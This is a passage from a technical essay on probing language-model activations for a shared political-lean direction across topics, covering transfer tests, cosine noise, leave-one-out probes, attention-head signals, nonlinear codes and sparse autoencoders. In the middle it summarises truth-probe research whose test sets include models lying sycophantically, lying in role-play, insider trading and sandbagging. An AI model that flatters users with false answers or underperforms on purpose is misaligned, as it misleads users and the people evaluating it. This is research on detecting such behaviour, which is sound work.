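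Opinion questions can mix directions in the same way. Someone on the left will usually agree that the rich should pay more tax and disagree that abortion should be illegal. Suppose the activations encode an answer's political lean along g and its agreement or disagreement with the statement along e. The left–right difference is then g + e on taxes and g − e on abortion. If g and e have equal length and are at right angles, the cosine similarity between these differences is 0, and a probe trained on taxes does no better than chance on abortion. If both have length 3 and σ = 1, a probe along g alone would reach an AUC of 0.98 on both topics.

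A researcher can remove this problem by writing statements on both sides of each topic, so that "abortion should be legal" appears as often as "abortion should be illegal". Agreement then cancels out of the average. Other opposing parts are harder to remove because they belong to the positions themselves. The American left usually wants the government to do more about taxes and less about abortion, so a direction for government action could serve as e however the researcher words the statements. Adding questions such as whether public insurance should pay for abortions would help, because the left-leaning answer there is that the government should do more.

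In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected instead that the model, rather than the probe, caused the failure on negated statements. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements from the same six topics and tested them on the negated versions in eight Llama models.

| Model, with and without assistant training | Topics on which transfer succeeded |
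|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0 of 6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5 of 6 without, 6 of 6 with |

Bao and colleagues conclude that only capable models have a consistent truth direction. The trend across models is clear, but their test cannot distinguish a missing direction from a mixed one. They counted any AUC above 0.5 as a success, so 0.51 passed, while 0.08 would have failed despite showing a strong inverse relationship. Bürger and colleagues found a general direction in the assistant version of Llama 2 13B, one of the models in which transfer failed on two topics. The trend could also arise because more capable models have a smaller polarity part relative to their general part. This explanation fits Bao and colleagues' remark that the affirmative and general directions become more alike in stronger models. Neither team trained probes on both kinds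 of statement in Llama 2 7B, so its score of zero could mean that the direction is either missing or mixed.

### Small samples make identical directions look different

A topic vector is an estimate, and small errors add up across thousands of dimensions. Suppose taxes and abortion have exactly the same left–right difference v, and a researcher estimates v separately for each topic from n left-leaning and n right-leaning texts.

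The average of n activations has an error variance of σ²/n in each coordinate. Subtracting one average from another doubles this to 2σ²/n, and over d coordinates the error has an expected squared length of 2σ²d/n. The errors in the two estimates are independent and so nearly at right angles, which means that they add a lot to the lengths of the vectors and almost nothing to the dot product. The expected cosine similarity is therefore about

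‖v‖² / (‖v‖² + 2σ²d/n)

For d = 4,096, σ = 1 and ‖v‖ = 4, the results are as follows.

| Texts per side, per topic | Cosine of the two estimates | AUC of either estimate on new texts from either topic |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

With 100 texts per side, two estimates of the same direction look almost unrelated by cosine, yet each sorts texts on both topics quite well. Most of the estimation error lies in directions that have nothing to do with lean, so it lowers the cosine much more than the AUC. A researcher who finds a low cosine and good transfer should suspect noise before concluding that the topics have separate directions.

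The split-half correction estimates how much of a low cosine comes from noise. The researcher randomly divides the tax texts into two halves, computes a vector from each and takes their cosine similarity, r_tax. Doing the same for abortion gives r_abortion. These show how well each vector agrees with a second estimate of itself. If c is the cosine between a tax half and an abortion half, then

corrected cosine = c / √(r_tax × r_abortion)

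In the example, halves with 100 texts per side give values of about 0.16 for r_tax, r_abortion and c, so the corrected cosine is 1. A researcher who compares vectors from the full samples instead first has to replace each r with 2r/(1 + r), because the full samples contain twice as many texts and are less noisy.

The correction cannot recover information that the texts do not contain. Two unrelated random directions in d dimensions have a cosine similarity that varies around 0 with a standard deviation of about 1/√d, which is 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions. With 100 texts per side in each half, the correction divides by 0.16, which raises this to about 0.10. That is small enough to distinguish identical directions from unrelated ones, but not a true cosine of 0.10 from 0. With 1,000 texts per side in each half, the standard deviation of the corrected value falls to about 0.02. The correction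 also does not remove the effect of mixing. In the earlier example with a = 1 and b = 3, the corrected cosine would still be 0.10, because that is the true cosine of the topic vectors.

Vicidomini applied the same kind of correction to tables of cosine similarities. For each of 14 small models, he estimated truth directions for 33 categories of fact, using 60 pairs of statements per category, and repeated the process with four random samples. In OLMo 2 1B, tables from different samples had an average correlation of 0.59. When he kept only the 13 categories whose own direction worked at least moderately well, the correlation rose to 0.91. Much of the apparent instability came from categories where the model had hardly any direction to estimate. A search for shared political structure should likewise start by checking that the tax vector works on new tax texts and the abortion vector on new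 abortion texts.

The chance level of 1/√d also assumes that activations vary equally in every dimension, and real activations do not. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) estimate that their data has fewer than 100 effective dimensions, out of 8,192. Chance cosines between noisy difference-of-means vectors would then have a standard deviation of at least 0.1. The similarity of −0.17 that Hu and colleagues report for one pair of political vectors would be about 11 standard deviations from zero if activations varied equally in 4,096 dimensions, but less than two standard deviations from zero if they varied equally in only 100. It is safer to measure the chance level directly, by shuffling the left and right labels within each topic many times and recomputing the cosine each time.

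### Cosine similarity ignores how much activations vary

Ordinary cosine similarity treats every coordinate alike, including those that have almost no effect on a probe's scores. For example, two probes might have weights (1, 10) and (1, −10), with activations whose first coordinate has a variance of 1 and whose second has a variance of 0.0001. The cosine similarity of the weights is (1 − 100)/101, or −0.98, so the probes appear nearly opposite. But the second coordinate typically varies by only 0.01, so even with a weight of 10 it changes a score by about 0.1, while the first coordinate changes it by about 1. The two probes would therefore rank almost any set of texts in nearly the same order.

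The remedy is to weight the cosine by Σ, the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. For probes w₁ and w₂ the weighted version is

w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ × w₂ᵀΣw₂)

In the example, the formula gives (1 − 0.01)/(1 + 0.01), or +0.98. This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the texts used to compute Σ. The ordinary cosine can also be too high, as with weights of (1, 10) and (−1, 10), which have a cosine of +0.98 although their scores have a correlation of −0.98.

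Trained linear probes are more prone to this problem than difference-of-means vectors. A probe can put large weights on coordinates that barely vary if that helps it fit the training texts. A difference-of-means vector has only small entries for those coordinates, because the averages it compares can hardly differ there.

The choice of measure matters for one of the main claims against a general truth direction. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained a separate linear probe for each of several tasks in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and transfer succeeded only between well-aligned probes. The probes also relied on almost entirely different coordinates. The team concluded that different domains occupy orthogonal subspaces, but acknowledged that cosine similarity is a coarse measure.

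A cosine of 0.5 is weak evidence against a shared direction, because it is far from the 0 of orthogonal vectors. In the mixing example, the cosine is 0.5 when a = b, meaning that the shared and separate parts of each vector are equally large. The use of different coordinates is also weak evidence, because a signal spread across many coordinates can be read from different subsets of them. The failed transfer is stronger evidence than either, though mixing could still explain it.

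Ying and colleagues re-examined the question in Llama 3.3 70B with a wider range of material. Their true and false statements were definitional, empirical, logical, ethical or fictional (for example, about a character in a novel). They also added two new kinds of lie. In the sycophantic set, the model had changed its answer to a science question to one preferred by a user who claimed to be an expert. In the "expectation-inverted" set, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement counted as a lie. Three older tests covered insider trading, lying while playing a role and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming).

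Every probe had an AUC above 0.95 on new examples of its own kind. Probes trained on any of the five kinds of statement also worked well on the other four, but their AUC was only about 0.55, close to chance, on the two new kinds of lie. The expectation-inverted probe scored about 0.28 on the ordinary statements. As with negation, a score well below chance suggests a relationship with a reversed sign, which makes sense when the prompt has reversed what counts as a lie.

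Ordinary cosine similarity predicted these transfer results poorly. It was near zero for most pairs, including definitional and empirical statements, where transfer reached an AUC of 0.99. Across all pairs, it accounted for 56% of the variation in transfer AUC (R² = 0.56), while the covariance-weighted version accounted for 98%. In simulations of five kinds of data with known true relationships, the weighted measure accounted for at least 95% of the variation each time, and the ordinary one for between 1% and 55%.

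This is convincing evidence that a low ordinary cosine need not mean separate representations. The 98% figure is less surprising than it looks, though, because the weighted cosine is closely related to transfer. If a probe trained on empirical statements sorts them almost perfectly, any other probe whose scores correlate strongly with its scores must sort them well too. A low weighted cosine therefore adds little to a failed transfer test. If the topic vectors mix a shared direction with large separate parts, the weighted cosine and transfer will both be low.

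### A probe trained on every topic can succeed with nothing shared

Ying and colleagues next trained a single probe on all the domains together. It performed well on every domain, about as well as the best single-domain probe. They infer that domain-general truth directions exist and that the transfer tests had failed to find them.

A direction that sorts several topics is weaker evidence of a shared direction than it seems, because a sum of unrelated topic directions, such as t + a for taxes and abortion, can sort every topic that went into it. Suppose that six political topics have left–right differences at right angles to one another, each of length 4 in noise with σ = 1. The sum of the six has a cosine similarity of 1/√6, or 0.41, with each topic's own direction. By the formula for transfer, its AUC is Φ(4 × 0.41/√2), or about 0.88, on every topic, even though the topics share nothing.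 With only two topics, the AUC would be 0.98.

Larger differences within each domain make the problem worse. If each of the ten domains in the truth study had a difference of length 8, the sum of those differences would have an AUC of 0.96 even if the domains shared no direction. The near-perfect scores within domains do not rule out differences this large, because AUC cannot exceed 1 however far apart the two groups are.

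Leaving one topic out of training shows whether the topics share a direction. If they share nothing, the sum of the other five topic directions is at right angles to the sixth, and its AUC on that topic is 0.5. If they share a direction, the sum still contains it. The next table compares six unrelated topics with six whose vectors share a small component, which gives any two of them a cosine of 0.10. All the vectors have length 4.

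| Training and test | AUC, nothing shared | AUC, small shared part |
|---|---|---|
| Train on taxes, test on abortion | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Train on all six topics, test on each | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Train on the five others, test on abortion | 0.50 | 0.70 |

Joint training gives similar results in both cases, but training on the other five topics and testing on abortion gives clearly different ones. This test is more sensitive than training on taxes alone because the shared part adds up across the five training topics, while the separate parts point in different directions and partly average out. As the number of training topics grows, the AUC on abortion would approach 0.81, the value for the shared direction itself.

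Bürger and colleagues ran this kind of test for truth, and t_G passed it on all six of their topics. Ying and colleagues do not describe training the joint probe on all domains but one. They held out a fifth of the data at a time, which tests the probe on new examples from domains it was trained on. Their later experiments provide some of the missing evidence.

The closest evidence comes from comparing models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. Probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements had an AUC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the assistant versions. A sum of separate directions can't explain these results, because the probes' training data included no sycophantic lies. Sycophantic lies therefore seem to share something with the other statements, but in the assistant versions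 it is far too weak to explain the joint probe's success on sycophancy.

The team also looked for several general directions. They trained a probe on all the domains, removed its direction from the activations, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated the process. This produced five directions at right angles to one another, each accurate in every domain. The accuracy of the best one ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on insider-trading cases. After removing these five and others that worked for groups of domains, the team could still find directions that worked in one domain and mostly failed elsewhere.

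The repeated success rules out the simplest version of the sum, in which each domain has only one direction of its own. In that case, once the sum was removed, any remaining direction's gaps across the domains would have to add up to zero, so it could not sort every domain the right way round. But if each domain has five or more directions of its own, they can form five separate sums, each using a different direction from every domain. This is a real possibility, since the team found further directions in individual domains even after all the removals.

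Another experiment gives better evidence of partial sharing. The team erased all the linear information about one kind of truth and retrained the probes. A probe trained on a different kind still worked perfectly on its own examples. It also transferred to some other domains but not all, and which ones depended on the kind of truth the team had erased. Joint training can build a direction by summing separate ones, but that cannot explain these results, because they measure transfer. They suggest that groups of domains share directions that other domains lack. When the team fitted a simple model of overlapping subspaces to the results, it assigned the most capacity to subspaces shared by three to six domains, rather than to one shared by all. In the appendix, the team describes the underlying directions as "structurally patchwork" and attributes some transfer failures to this, not just to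 a lack of varied training data. That is a weaker claim than the one they draw from joint training.

In a steering test, the team added different directions to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B as it processed 1,024 factual questions, and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer relative to a wrong one. The domain-specific directions raised this relative log-probability by 0.05 on average. The general direction lowered it by 0.07, because it made both answers more likely but increased the log-probability of the wrong one more.

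Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy, which doesn't help on factual questions. The domain-specific direction for sycophancy did even more harm. The paper also says the general directions may be "superpositions of domain-specific ones", with only the domain-specific directions affecting what the model writes. The general direction would then be a sum like the one described above. The steering result does not confirm this, because if effects simply added up, a sum of directions that help on average should help too. The comparison is also indirect. The team extracted the domain-specific directions after removing the general one, so these are not the parts that would have been added to form it. All the effects were small, and they changed the model's confidence without reliably changing its answers.

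Leaving one topic out would also be a useful test of the single left–right probe that Hu and colleagues trained on 17 topics. A researcher could train on 16 of them and test on abortion, if the statements on each topic include both left-leaning and right-leaning proposals. Success would be good evidence of a shared direction unless left and right texts also differed on every topic in something like length or source. Failure would still be ambiguous, because abortion's direction might have a large part specific to that topic or an opposing part that cancels the shared one. A researcher who has texts only on taxes and abortion cannot run this test, because training on one topic and testing on the other is the ordinary transfer test.

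## Could the shared structure be spread out or nonlinear?

Most searches look for a single direction, often in a single part of the model. Even with enough texts and a suitable similarity measure, they could miss other ways a model might connect taxes and abortion. Researchers often group these together as "distributed" or "nonlinear" codes, but not all of them can be detected with the same tools.

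In a spread-out code, many neurons or attention heads each carry a little of the signal. A weighted sum of their activations still recovers the lean, so the code is one direction in the space of all their activations. A multidimensional code needs two or more directions, as the position of a clock hand needs both a horizontal and a vertical coordinate. In a nonlinear code, the lean depends on something like the product of two coordinates, so no weighted sum recovers it. The table also includes a case from claim 3, in which the shared variable lies earlier in the model.

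| Form of the shared lean | Searches that can miss it | Searches that can find it |
|---|---|---|
| One direction, split over many heads | Probing one head at a time | A linear probe on all the heads together |
| One direction, copied to many heads | Ablating or steering a few heads | A linear probe on almost any of the heads |
| Several dimensions | A transfer test between two topics | Comparing the vectors of many topics |
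| One axis, with its sign reversed on some topics | A pooled linear probe | A transfer test that treats scores far below 0.5 as evidence |
| One early variable, later copied onto separate directions | Any probe applied after the copying | Changing the early variable |

### A signal spread over many heads is still one direction

Suppose a model has 1,024 attention heads. In each head, left texts score 0.1 higher than right texts on average, and the scores have noise with a standard deviation of 1, independent between heads. By the AUC formula from the previous section, one head has an AUC of Φ(0.1/√2), or 0.53. Adding the scores of k heads multiplies the gap by k but the noise by only √k, so the AUC becomes Φ(0.1√k/√2).

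| Heads added together | AUC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 |
| 32 | 0.66 |
| 256 | 0.87 |
| 1,024 | 0.99 |

With 100 left and 100 right texts, the standard error of an AUC near chance is about 0.04. So a researcher who tested the heads one at a time could easily conclude that none of them tracked lean, even though their sum sorts the texts almost perfectly. The gain from summing depends on the heads' noise being independent. If the noise in every pair of heads were correlated at 0.01, the sum of all 1,024 would have an AUC of only 0.75.

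In the three models Kim and colleagues studied (Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B), the signal appears to be repeated across many attention heads rather than divided among them. Each model has 32 layers of 32 heads, and they trained a separate ideology probe on each head. Many heads in the middle layers reached rank correlations of around 0.8. Averaging the predictions of the best 32 heads raised the top correlation only slightly, from 0.854 to 0.870 in Llama 2 and by similar amounts in the other two models. If the heads' errors were independent, averaging 32 predictions would have raised the correlation to about 0.99. The heads must therefore make largely the same errors, perhaps because they share the same inaccurate representation of a lawmaker.

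Party could also account for most of the heads' rank correlation of 0.85. If the two parties were equal in size and their scores did not overlap, a probe that separated Democrats from Republicans perfectly but ordered the members of each party at random would reach 0.75.

When many heads carry copies of the same signal, its direction is easy to find with a probe but hard to remove. Ablating one head leaves the signal intact in the others, so an ablation that changes nothing is weak evidence that the head's direction has no role. Finding no effect from steering a few heads is weak evidence for the same reason. Kim and colleagues steered between 16 and 96 heads at once and found that steering more heads had a larger effect. The general political neurons from the fine-tuning experiments might each hold part of a signal or a full copy of it, and testing them only as a group cannot show which.

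### What steering many heads shows about untrained issues

In the probes' training prompts, Kim and colleagues asked the models for a statement by a named lawmaker and did not mention an issue. All nine issues on which they later steered the models were therefore new to the probes. When they steered 64 or more heads, the correlation between steering strength and the essays' political slant was 0.61 in Llama 2, 0.40 in Mistral and 0.38 in Vicuna.

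The nine issues included abortion but not taxes. The closest test to an economic issue used the 2023 United Auto Workers strike over wages and benefits. Kim and colleagues gave Llama 2 a neutral summary of the strike and had it write 21 essays at different steering strengths. Steering strength had a correlation of 0.47 with the essays' slant, but with so few essays the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.75. This is modest evidence that a direction that affects the model's slant on abortion also affects its slant on at least one economic question.

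GPT-4o rated the slant of the essays by judging the writer's ideology, which can change even if the writer's position does not. When Kim and colleagues steered Llama 2 on a law that promotes nuclear energy, both the left-steered and the right-steered examples supported the law, but the first praised its environmental benefits and the second its limits on fuel imports from Russia and China. On the strike, by contrast, the right-steered example called the action unnecessary, while the left-steered one defended the workers' demands. A better test for a shared opinion direction would score positions (such as whether taxes should rise) separately from partisan language.

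The vectors could also be sums of separate directions. A probe trained on several topics can return such a sum. For example, most conservative lawmakers oppose both higher taxes and abortion, so a probe trained on lawmakers may combine a direction for each issue. A vector trained only on tax texts would be a cleaner test, because including a separate abortion direction would not help it fit those texts.

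Gurgurov and colleagues steered an even larger share of a model, a quarter of the attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B. They first trained a probe on each head using 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative English texts, and the best probe classified 90% of texts correctly. They then added a difference-of-means vector to each of the 256 most accurate heads. In English, this moved the model's average Political Compass position towards the intended side under all 11 wordings of the prompt. The same English vectors also shifted answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French, so they seem to capture something more general than English political vocabulary.

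However, average positions do not show which opinions moved. The test has 14 propositions on the economy and six on sex, and a breakdown by subject would have shown whether the same vectors affected both. Steering also made many answers unusable in some languages. When the team steered Turkish answers to the left at the strength used for the main English results, about 33 of the 62 propositions received no usable answer, compared with fewer than one before steering. The average Turkish position is therefore hard to interpret.

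Two topics can also use the same heads without sharing a direction. Nourji (2026) asks whether the heads that best predict ideology in the US Congress are also the best for the European Parliament. Such overlap would show that the model uses the same parts for both. But a head's output has many dimensions (128 in Llama 2 7B), so one head can represent the two topics in perpendicular directions. Conversely, different heads can write to the same direction in the residual stream.

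### When the shared code needs several dimensions

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found clear examples of multidimensional representations outside politics. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the activations for the days of the week lie in order around a circle, and so do those for the months. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicated that the models use these circles to work out, for instance, which day comes two days after Monday.

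No single direction can put the days of the week in their circular order, because Sunday has to be next to both Saturday and Monday. A linear probe can still pick out any one day, because a straight line can separate any point on a circle from the rest. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) cite Engels and colleagues' work on these circles as evidence of nonlinear encoding. Engels and colleagues describe the circles as linear in the sense that each lies within a low-dimensional linear subspace, and nonlinear only in the sense that the subspace has more than one dimension.

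They also define what separates a true multidimensional feature from several simpler ones that happen to lie together. A feature is reducible if, after some rotation and shift, its coordinates split into two groups that either vary independently or are never active at the same time. The circle of days is irreducible because knowing one coordinate of a point narrows down the other, and both are usually active.

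Any two directions lie in a common plane, so finding that the tax and abortion directions do is weak evidence of shared structure. A claim about a shared subspace needs more topics. Ten unrelated left–right differences would spread over ten dimensions, so it would be informative if the differences for ten topics all lay close to one plane. A researcher could fit a plane to nine topics, leaving out abortion, and measure the share of the abortion vector's squared length that falls inside it. If activations varied equally in 100 dimensions, that share would be about 2% for an unrelated vector.

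An ordinary search for one shared direction can fail even when the topics share a plane. Suppose the left–right difference vectors for tax, abortion and immigration have equal lengths and point 120 degrees apart in one plane. They add up to zero, so the three left–right gaps along any direction do too. The gaps can't all be positive, so left can't score above right on all three topics along any single direction.

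A more sensitive test uses the plane to learn a new topic from very few texts. Suppose the mean activations of left and right abortion texts differ by a vector of length 4, the noise in each coordinate has σ = 1, and a researcher has only ten texts from each side. A difference-of-means vector computed from all 4,096 coordinates would have an AUC of about 0.65 on new abortion texts, because the vector would be mostly noise. If the researcher first projected the activations onto a plane found from other topics, and the abortion difference lay in that plane, the AUC would be above 0.99. Projecting onto random planes would provide a baseline.

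The labels also limit how many dimensions a search can find. DW-NOMINATE has more than one dimension, but Kim and colleagues used only the first, and a probe trained on one number per lawmaker returns one direction. Hu and colleagues learned four vectors, one for each group of topics, which allows for more dimensions, but the number of vectors comes from how they grouped the topics.

### The same axis with opposite signs

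The first of two worked examples concerns a reversal of sign. Let y be +1 for left texts and −1 for right texts, and let q be +1 for tax texts and −1 for abortion texts. Suppose the activation has two relevant coordinates:

h = (yq, q)

The second coordinate gives the topic. The first gives the lean, but with its sign reversed on abortion.

| Text | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
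| Tax, left | +1 | +1 |
| Tax, right | −1 | +1 |
| Abortion, left | −1 | −1 |
| Abortion, right | +1 | −1 |

The two left rows average to (0, 0), and so do the two right rows, so a difference-of-means vector computed from both topics is zero. A linear probe trained on equal numbers of each kind of text also gets weights of zero, so its accuracy is 50%, or chance. Every direction has an AUC of exactly 0.5, although a well-placed threshold could classify three of the four kinds of text correctly. Multiplying the two coordinates gives yq², which equals y, so a probe that can use products recovers the lean on both topics perfectly.

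A probe trained only on tax texts would also reveal the structure, because its AUC on abortion texts would be 0. Ablating the first coordinate would remove the lean from both topics.

Kim and colleagues may have found a reversal like this between countries. They applied their US-trained probes to Llama 2's activations while it imitated lawmakers from 411 political parties outside the United States. Across all the parties, the probes' predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.53 with the parties' left–right scores. The correlation was about 0.92 in New Zealand and Australia, but negative in some countries. Some of the negative values may be due to chance, since each country has few parties. But if the sign does reverse in some countries, the overall correlation of 0.53 understates how much the model uses the US axis elsewhere.

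The axis for government action described in the previous section would also produce a reversed sign, so the reversal does not prove that the shared axis represents political lean. If the government-action axis caused the reversal, the two topics would still share structure, but it would concern the role of government.

### One early variable, two separate directions

The second example develops the one given earlier for claim 3, in which a variable z at layer 5 (+1 for left, −1 for right) sets the lean on both topics. At layer 20 the activation is

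h = z·v(topic)

where v(taxes) is t, v(abortion) is a, and t and a are at right angles, so transfer between the topics is at chance.

A transformer could do this with very few neurons. Let T be 1 if the text is about taxes and 0 otherwise, and let ReLU(x) be x if x is positive and 0 if it isn't. Then

zT = ReLU(z + T − 1) − ReLU(−z + T − 1)

This equals z on a tax text and 0 on any other text. Two neurons can therefore write z onto the tax direction only when the text is about taxes, and two more can do the same for abortion.

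A better probe at layer 20 does not solve the problem. Suppose two unrelated variables set the two leans in a second model. If its left and right texts are equally common, its tax activations are split equally between +t and −t, and its abortion activations between +a and −a, as in the first model. Since each text covers only one topic, the two models produce identical collections of activations, and no readout of those activations, however flexible, can tell the models apart. By Engels and colleagues' definition, the feature at layer 20 is reducible in both models, because the tax and abortion coordinates are never active at the same time.

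This pure case is less likely in a real transformer, because z should remain in the residual stream unless some layer cancels it or z belongs to a different token. If z remains, it appears in both topic vectors as a small shared part, and the mixing problem from the previous section applies.

To distinguish the two models, a researcher could have each one write about both topics in the voice of the same speaker, for several hundred speakers. If one variable sets both leans, the tax and abortion readings should rise and fall together. They would also do so if the model had learned each speaker's positions on taxes and abortion as separate facts. The decisive test would change z at layer 5, leave everything else about the speaker alone, and check whether both leans reverse. Replacing the whole activation for one speaker's name with another's would not be enough, because it would also replace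 any separate facts about the speaker.

Research on personas suggests that political cues can do more than add a fixed vector. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) compares models' representations of the 10,000 most common English words under a liberal and a conservative persona. It uses 33 axes of meaning, each built from ten pairs of opposite terms, and reports that the persona reorganises the relations between words. Adding the same vector to every word would leave the differences between words unchanged, so a change in those differences would mean that the persona's effect depends on the word, much as z's effect depends on the topic. However, the study covers words rather than opinions on policy.

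### How common are nonlinear codes?

The direct evidence on political lean favours a linear encoding. Kim and colleagues trained small neural networks to predict lawmakers' ideology from the same attention heads as their linear probes, and the best correlations barely changed. They rose from 0.854 to 0.855 in Llama 2 and from 0.861 to 0.872 in Vicuna, and fell from 0.846 to 0.838 in Mistral.

That result does not apply to the examples above. The training prompts all had the same form and named no issue, so the sign of a direction could not depend on the topic. A fair test would be to record activations as the model writes about taxes and abortion in the voices of the same lawmakers, then check whether a nonlinear probe does better than a linear one across both topics.

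*Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) gives a rough measure of how much nonlinear structure a model contains in general. Claflin trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of OpenLLaMA 3B, then trained a second network to predict the autoencoder's errors from its latents. The second network reduced the error by about 23%. Products of latents, which are the nonlinear terms, provided only 4.5% of that reduction, or roughly 1% of the original error, and weighted sums provided the rest. The estimate is uncertain because it covers one model, one layer and one kind of nonlinear term. A small share of the activation could also have a large effect on behaviour. Still, the result gives little reason to expect that most of a model's content is nonlinear.

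Nonlinear codes are also harder to search for. A linear probe on 4,096 coordinates has 4,096 weights, while a probe that uses every square and product has about 8.4 million more. Such a probe needs far more texts, so its failure may be only weak evidence that no nonlinear code exists. A researcher could first reduce the activations to the 50 dimensions in which they vary most, which leaves only 1,275 squares and products. But the probe would then miss a code in any other dimension.

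### A flexible enough probe can find structure anywhere

Researchers could respond to all these possibilities by using a more powerful probe whenever a linear one fails, but success might then be uninformative. Even a linear probe with 4,096 weights and a constant can fit any left and right labels, including random ones, on up to 4,097 texts, provided that their activations have no unusual alignments.

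Sutter and colleagues show that interventions do not remove this danger. They examine causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network implements a hypothesised algorithm. The researcher chooses an alignment map, a reversible function that translates activations into the algorithm's variables. The researcher then replaces the part of an activation that supposedly holds one variable with its value from another input, and checks whether the network's output changes as it would if the network implemented the algorithm.

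The team proved that if the map is unrestricted, any network can be matched to any algorithm that solves the same task. The proof assumes, among other things, that each layer keeps all the information about the input and can still produce every possible output. Constructing the map requires complete knowledge of the network, which the team describes as an extreme form of overfitting.

Their experiments show that training can find such maps in practice. One task was to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The hypothesised algorithm had one internal variable, the order of the names. With a nonlinear map, the algorithm matched Pythia language models almost perfectly even when their weights were random and they could not do the task. With linear maps, the match followed the model's real performance much more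 closely, and became near-perfect only once the 410-million-parameter model had finished training.

The hypothesised algorithm could have one variable for political lean that sets the answers on both taxes and abortion. A researcher with a flexible enough map might find that variable even in a model whose opinions on the two topics have nothing in common. The same map might also match the model to an algorithm with two separate variables, and then the result would support neither hypothesis.

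### Controls, held-out topics and limits on complexity

Sutter and colleagues review several safeguards that came out of the older debate about probes. One is a control task, in which the researcher trains the same probe on meaningless labels. If the probe does nearly as well on those, its success on the real labels shows mainly that it is flexible. Kim and colleagues ran a control of this kind by shuffling the ideology scores among lawmakers, and the best head's correlation fell to about 0.15, roughly what chance would produce when picking the best of 1,024 heads.

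Their second control replaced each score y with sin(10y), which rises and falls several times between left and right. Linear probes still reached correlations of about 0.55. This is probably because the scores cluster by party and the average sine differs between the clusters, so a probe that detects party can partly predict the sine. A control label should therefore have no link to party.

A useful control for shared structure is to swap the left and right labels on one topic and retrain the pooled probe. If the topics share nothing, the probe will do equally well, because it can combine t with −a as easily as with a. If the topics share one direction and nothing else, the probe will fall to chance. But the control is not very sensitive to partial sharing. In the previous section's example, with a shared part of length 1 and separate parts of length 3, the AUC would be 0.95 with the true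 labels and 0.93 with the swapped ones.

Testing a probe on topics left out of its training is stricter than testing it on new texts about the same topics. The nonlinear maps that Sutter and colleagues trained worked on new sentences, but in a further experiment they failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. Testing a political probe on new texts about taxes and abortion, after training it on both topics, is like testing those maps on new sentences with familiar names, because a flexible probe could pass by learning a separate rule for each topic. If the probe trains only on other topics and then classifies abortion texts correctly, separate rules for the training topics cannot explain the result. The probe must not contain political information before training, though, because a probe built from a pretrained language model could supply its own association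 between the topics.

A researcher can also limit a probe's complexity, or report how accuracy grows as complexity increases. The minimum description length approach combines the two by counting the bits needed to record the labels using the probe, plus the bits needed to describe the probe itself. Suppose half of 1,000 abortion texts lean left and half lean right. Recording their labels without a probe takes 1,000 bits. If a probe trained on other topics assigns 90% probability to its predictions and is right 90% of the time, the labels take about 469 bits. A new probe trained on abortion texts might predict as well, but the researcher would have to add the bits needed to describe it. The number of bits saved by reusing the old probe measures how much the topics share.

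None of these safeguards determines how complex a probe should be. Sutter and colleagues say the earlier debate never settled this question and recommend deciding case by case.

### "No shared structure" needs a stated class of readouts

The claim that taxes and abortion share no structure is therefore ambiguous until we specify which readouts count. It can easily be true if only single directions count, but it is almost always false if any function counts. As long as each text produces a different activation, a lookup table from activations to leans can give the correct lean for every tax and abortion text, even in a network with random weights.

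A sensible class is the set of readouts that the model's later layers could use. Attention heads and neurons read the residual stream through weighted sums, so it makes sense to start with linear probes. But the four-neuron example shows that a single layer can also combine lean with topic, so the class should include simple products of the two. A researcher could then report, for example, that no linear readout of lean at layer 16, and no product of such a readout with the topic, transferred from the other topics to abortion with an AUC more than 0.05 from chance. That claim is much narrower than a claim of independence, but other researchers can test it.

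## What can a sparse autoencoder miss?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its dictionary without any labels for political lean. Its training can favour topical latents over a general one even when two topics share a direction. If the dictionary has separate latents for tax cuts and abortion rights but none for lean in general, that is therefore weak evidence that the two topics don't share a direction.

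### Why sparse training favours topical latents

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation h into a list of latent values z, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation by adding up one vector per latent:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The decoder vectors are the dictionary. The usual training objective is to minimise

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) with an L1 penalty is trained to minimize the reconstruction error plus λ times the total activity of its latents. A top-k SAE has no L1 penalty and keeps only the k largest latent values for each activation. Neither version has a term that rewards latents for matching the directions the model uses.

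Suppose that g is a shared left–right direction, t is the direction for "about taxes" and a is the direction for "about abortion". All three have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Left-leaning texts about abortion have the activation g + a, and right-leaning ones have −g + a. Texts about taxes follow the same pattern, with t in place of a. Two different dictionaries of the same size can reconstruct the activations of all four kinds of text perfectly.

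| | Separate latents | Merged latents |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | Left; right; taxes; abortion | Left on taxes; right on taxes; left on abortion; right on abortion |
| Active latents per text | 2 | 1 |
| L1 cost per text | 2 | 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

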